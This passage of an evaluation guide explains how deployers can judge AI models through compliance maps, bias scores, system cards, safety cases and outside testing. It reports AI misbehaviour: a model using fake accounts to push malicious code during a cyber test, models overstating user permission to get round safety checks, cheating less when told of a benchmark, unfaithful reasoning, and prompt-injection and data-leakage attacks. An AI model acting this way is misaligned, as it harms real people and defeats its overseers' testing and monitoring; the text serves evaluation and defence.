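Their worked example is the leakage of personal data, which they link to seven frameworks. It uses published results for GPT-4-0314, a model from 2023. Testers put email addresses into the conversation and tried to get the model to reveal them. It never did when simply asked, but it revealed the address in 51% of trials after one example of a model disclosing such data, and in 84% after three. The method converts these rates into severities of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model on the highest, which gives it an E, the worst grade. Averaging the rates to 45% would have hidden how easily the protection broke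 down.

A test for a risk may meet only part of the framework requirement linked to that risk. Galdon Clavell and colleagues grade these links, and they rate the one to the AI Act "narrow" because the relevant passage is about attacks on confidentiality. The CV vendor could use the leakage test as evidence for part of Article 15, but it would need other tests for accuracy and for hidden instructions. Eticas keeps most of its severity limits private, so outsiders can check its severity grading only for the examples it has published.

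### Why a complete map is not proof of safety

The tool could still be bad at choosing staff even if the vendor fills every gap in the compliance map and passes every test. Its training labels recorded who got an interview, so 95% accuracy would mean that it reproduces past recruiters' decisions well. If those recruiters overlooked capable people who had taken years off to raise children, an accurate tool would rank them low too, and the map would still show a high accuracy figure with a document to support it.

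A complete map also becomes outdated. The Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", but smaller changes can matter too. Paul and Nandy's chatbot drew its answers from a collection of documents that staff rebuilt every week. After three rebuilds, the share of answers with invented content had risen from 3.2% to 7.1%, although nobody had changed the model. Ferrario describes a hypothetical hospital system that its provider retrains overnight while the hospital's engineers modify it separately. The provider insists it is still the same system, but many clinicians disagree.

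If the clothing chain starts using the CV tool to recruit warehouse staff, the old tests are little evidence of how well it ranks applicants for those jobs. The map should list the changes that trigger a retest, such as a new language or a new type of job.

Even a current map mostly contains evidence about written duties. Structured catalogues of tests have the same limit, and Forster and colleagues warn that completing one does not establish conformity with the Act, let alone safety. To find out whether the tool harms applicants, the vendor and the chain would need evidence from outside the ranking. They could interview a random sample of low-scoring applicants and compare the share who turn out to be suitable with the share among top-scoring applicants.

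## General-purpose models: what a developer's system card covers

The vendor in Ghent built its CV tool on another company's language model. Much of the evidence about such a model comes from its developer's system card, a published report on the model's tests, limits and safeguards.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, with one system card covering both it and Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. Readers of the card need to check which of the two each test used, because results for Mythos show what the model can do, while results for Fable show what most customers get.

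The main chapters match those in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, published on 1 September. Most cover catastrophic risks, misuse, the model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends. In the 5.1 card, the tests of bias and political integrity fill about 7 of more than 200 pages, and the description of the training data fills less than one page.

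Suppose a housing association wants to use Fable 5.2 to read tenants' repair requests, rate their urgency and draft replies. It would find some information on each of the five checks in the system card, but it would seldom find answers to questions about its own use of the model.

### Bias: scoring a stereotype

The 5.1 card covers political even-handedness, election integrity and the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), which researchers at New York University built around stereotypes in the United States. Each BBQ question follows a short story about two people from different groups. A story in this style might mention a Polish and a Dutch tenant who both phoned about their rent, then ask which of them had not paid. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A second version adds that the Dutch tenant was two months behind, which makes the Dutch tenant the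 right answer.

The score counts how often the model's answers follow the stereotype:

bias score = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype ÷ answers that name a person) − 1

A score of 1 means the answers always fit the stereotype, −1 means they always contradict it, and 0 means they do each equally often. For stories with too little information, the tester multiplies the result by the share of wrong answers. If a model correctly declines to choose in 980 of 1,000 such stories and names the stereotyped person in 15 of the other 20, its score is 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01, which is close to the ideal of 0 even though three-quarters of its mistakes follow the stereotype.

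Anthropic's summaries mostly compare each model with earlier ones. For example, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed than Opus 5 on political prompts and scored slightly lower on election integrity, though the latter difference was within the margin of error.

The housing association can't tell from any of this whether the model rates a broken boiler as less urgent when the tenant writes poor Dutch. Anthropic warns that the model's output quality varies by language. The association could describe the same 50 faults in fluent Dutch, poor Dutch and Polish, and compare the ratings.

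### Robustness: misuse and hidden instructions

Misuse tests measure how often a model helps with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones. Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. Opus 5.5 showed a similar pattern when tested as an agent, software that carries out tasks by itself. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds in production, it had the highest rate of helping with legitimate security work among the models tested and the lowest rate of refusing malicious requests. A developer can sometimes reduce both errors at once. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, made both errors less often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

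Results also depend on the product in which the model is used. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on Anthropic's website, claude.ai, where it receives additional safety instructions. A housing association that connects the model to its own software writes its own instructions, so it cannot rely on the better result.

For the association, prompt injection is probably the more serious danger. A document attached to a repair request could contain hidden instructions for the model to send out another tenant's details. Mythos 5.1 was Anthropic's most robust model to date on an external test of such attacks, and Opus 5.5 did at least as well as Opus 5 on every injection test in its card.

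Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency, quotes a 0.41% success rate for attacks on Fable 5 in coding tasks, from the model's June 2026 system card. The rate for the older Opus 4.8 was 2.09%. The testers allowed 200 attempts per scenario, so the risk depends on what the percentage counts. If it is the success rate per attempt, and attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 200 attempts has a 56% chance of succeeding at least once against Fable 5 and a 99% chance against Opus 4.8. The association can limit the damage from a successful attack by giving the model no access to other tenants' files.

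### Explainability: internal signals and written reasoning

Anthropic's researchers use interpretability tools to look for patterns in a large language model's internal activity that correspond to concepts, because nobody can read the model's weights the way they could read OXREC's. In the audit for the 5.2 card, an investigator with these tools reviewed each conversation, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. This can reveal something the model never wrote, but the result depends on whether the tools and the judge interpret the activity correctly.

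Developers also study the reasoning a model writes before it answers, known as its chain of thought. To test whether that reasoning is faithful, researchers can add a hint to a question and, when the hint changes the answer, check whether the reasoning mentions using it. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned using the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

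In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's cyber safeguards were off, and the model could reach the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

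In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test for AISI. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. A monitor who read only the reasoning could have mistaken a willingness to do harm for an honest misunderstanding. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

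Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Mythos 5.1 was among the best Anthropic had tested at this and at completing side tasks unnoticed. Anthropic treats these results as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

The housing association can still test the model's stated reasons from the outside, as a credit auditor does, by changing a request and comparing the ratings.

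### Provenance: a one-page description

Anthropic describes the training data for version 5.1 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. The company removed duplicates and filtered the data. Its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows robots.txt files and does not access pages that require a password. The data run up to June 2026. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a detailed commentary on the newer card, Mowshowitz (2026) finds no meaningful change in this section.

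The description includes the name of a crawler and a method, but no dataset, licence or proportion of the training mix. That is too little detail for even the short provenance record that researchers compiled for CommonPool. The separate summary of training content that the EU requires should give more, though Fable 5.1's got a poor grade for usefulness. The association can't tell from either document whether the model learned from Dutch housing law or from outdated web pages about it, so it has to check the drafts against current rules.

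### Compliance: three sets of rules for frontier developers

Anthropic explains how it meets its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53). New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
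|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Published July 2025; the AI Act's duties for these models began in August 2025 and enforcement in August 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Strictest duties apply to | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year | Broadly the same companies |
| Main duties | Write a safety framework, assess and reduce risks, report to the EU's AI Office | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model; protect whistleblowers | Publish and follow a safety framework |
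| Serious incidents | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours |

The Code is voluntary, but a developer that signs it can use it to show compliance with the AI Act. The Code also has chapters on transparency and copyright. The Act presumes a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The Code lists four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

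These rules require developers to write down how they judge risk and to follow what they wrote, but largely let them decide how much risk is acceptable. An unfair repair rating is far less serious than a catastrophe as California defines it. A system card that satisfies all three sets of rules may therefore not mention the harm the association is most likely to cause.

### Dangerous capabilities

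A capability test measures what a model could help someone do if they got past its safeguards. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, and also placed Mythos 5.2 below CB-2.

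In one exercise for the 5.2 card, teams worked with the model on difficult scientific projects, and graders rated their reports. The graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

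The participants were estimating work they did not do. Comparing them with equally skilled teams without the model would give firmer evidence. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on CB-2 but objects that Anthropic does not explain what result would have reversed it. He thinks the company collects a lot of data and then decides by intuition, though usually well.

He disagrees with Anthropic about a second capability, automating AI research, which could let models speed up the development of their successors beyond anyone's ability to check them. In its card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported that AI had not caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Shortly before version 5.2 was released, the testing organisation METR estimated the acceleration inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3. If doubling is the threshold, the main estimate is just below it and the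 upper end is well above, so the decision depends on how certain Anthropic needs to be before it acts.

### What a model does on its own initiative

A capable model is more dangerous if it takes harmful actions nobody asked for. Anthropic looks for such actions in simulated conversations and in its staff's use of the model. Monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had allowed, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses examined. A rate just under that would still mean almost 1,000 cases in ten million responses. The model did this to finish users' tasks, and Anthropic found no sign that it was pursuing its own aims.

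Anthropic publishes reports of some incidents between releases. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes, among other cases, a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some cases involved US government sites, and the company found minimal real-world impact. The housing association should look for such reports as well as the system card, because its own assistant could also submit a form in error.

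Incidents can also change the overall risk rating. In the 5.1 card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" instead of "very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain. Mowshowitz tentatively accepts the same rating for 5.2.

### Does the model recognise the test?

A language model can recognise that it is being tested without anyone having programmed it to, unlike Volkswagen's diesel software, which was programmed to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only while they lasted. In the 5.2 card, Anthropic reports that 43% of audited conversations scored at least 6 out of 10 for test recognition, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. A score of 6 means the internal signals connect the recognition to a concrete choice by the model.

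These figures come from the forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), which argues that the card leaves out the most useful number. The card reports how often recognising an evaluation influenced the model, but not how its behaviour changed or by how much.

One way to find out is to run the same test twice, with and without a clue. The forum writer peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered a tempting, forbidden shortcut:

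| | Cheating without the clue | Cheating when told it was a benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

A tester who gave Fable 5.2 the clue would have underestimated its cheating almost fivefold. The author spent only a couple of days on the work and calls the result tentative. The clue was also unusually explicit. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming test with exploitable flaws, so a low cheating rate in one kind of test is weak evidence about the rate in another.

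A model that believes it is being tested can also behave worse. Mythos 5 attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. A tester who dismissed this because the model "thought it was a test" would have dismissed a real attack. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. Later models behaved better in recreations of the incident, but XenoSpectrum reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether better training or test recognition explains the improvement.

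OpenAI faces the same difficulty and tracks how often its models reason about how they will be graded. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It begins with a claim, such as "staff can use this model without serious danger to outsiders". The developer divides this into smaller claims, gives evidence for each and states what could make them false. Without such an argument, a long list of test results leaves readers to work out whether the model is safe enough.

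Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) follows much of this form. It argues, for instance, that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from known faults. It lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A critic can dispute one numbered claim and see which conclusions depend on it.

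Reviewers also need to check how the claims depend on each other. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of attempting serious harm and the safeguards have a 5% chance of failing. The combined risk is 0.1% only if the two are independent. But a model that is good at hiding its intentions may also be good at evading monitors. If the safeguards fail half the time against such a model, the risk is 1%, ten times as high.

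OpenAI introduced safety cases in autumn 2026 after an unreleased research model gained limited internet access. The incident also led the company to pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It explained the changes in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A system card published at release comes too late to prevent this kind of incident, because the model can already act on real computers during training and testing.

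### Self-assessment and outside testers

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the 5.1 card. Its staff can remove safeguards and look inside the model, but the company has an interest in the results.

The company uses outside testers for some risks and says their findings contribute to its launch decisions. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access to the model with its reasoning visible. It also received scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. For the 5.2 card, METR (2026) judged the new model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

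METR worked without pay, which removes one incentive to please Anthropic. Anthropic could review and edit the text, but METR approved the final version. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and METR had less internal information for them than for its later estimate of the acceleration inside the company. METR (2026) stated that its evaluation of Opus 5.5 was not intended to verify compliance with Anthropic's thresholds or assess the model's alignment.

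Publishing a system card lets outsiders catch problems that the developer did not see as problems. The card for Fable 5 disclosed that the model applied hidden safeguards to some requests about developing advanced language models. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible, as the programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog. Outsiders would have had a much harder time discovering the policy if the card had left it out.

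### What is left for the deployer

Anthropic cannot foresee that a housing association will use its model to rank leaking roofs, and the association cannot inspect the model's internal activity. Each can collect evidence that the other can't:

| Question | Evidence from the developer | Test by the housing association |
|---|---|---|
| Does it treat people alike? | BBQ and political questions | Same fault, different languages and names |
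| Can hidden text mislead it? | Success rates of attacks on the model | Attacks on the whole system, including attachments |
| Are its reasons true? | Studies of internal signals and written reasoning | Remove the stated reason and compare ratings |
| Does it act without permission? | Audits and incident reports | Trial with copies of tenant files and no power to send messages |

If its use were high-risk under the EU AI Act, the association would have legal duties as a deployer in addition to these tests. It can also ask Anthropic or a software supplier for results the card omits, such as prompt injection rates for the kinds of document its tenants send.

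Anthropic replaced version 5.1 with 5.2 after ten weeks, so the association will have to repeat its tests often. It should keep its test requests private so they do not end up in a future model's training data.
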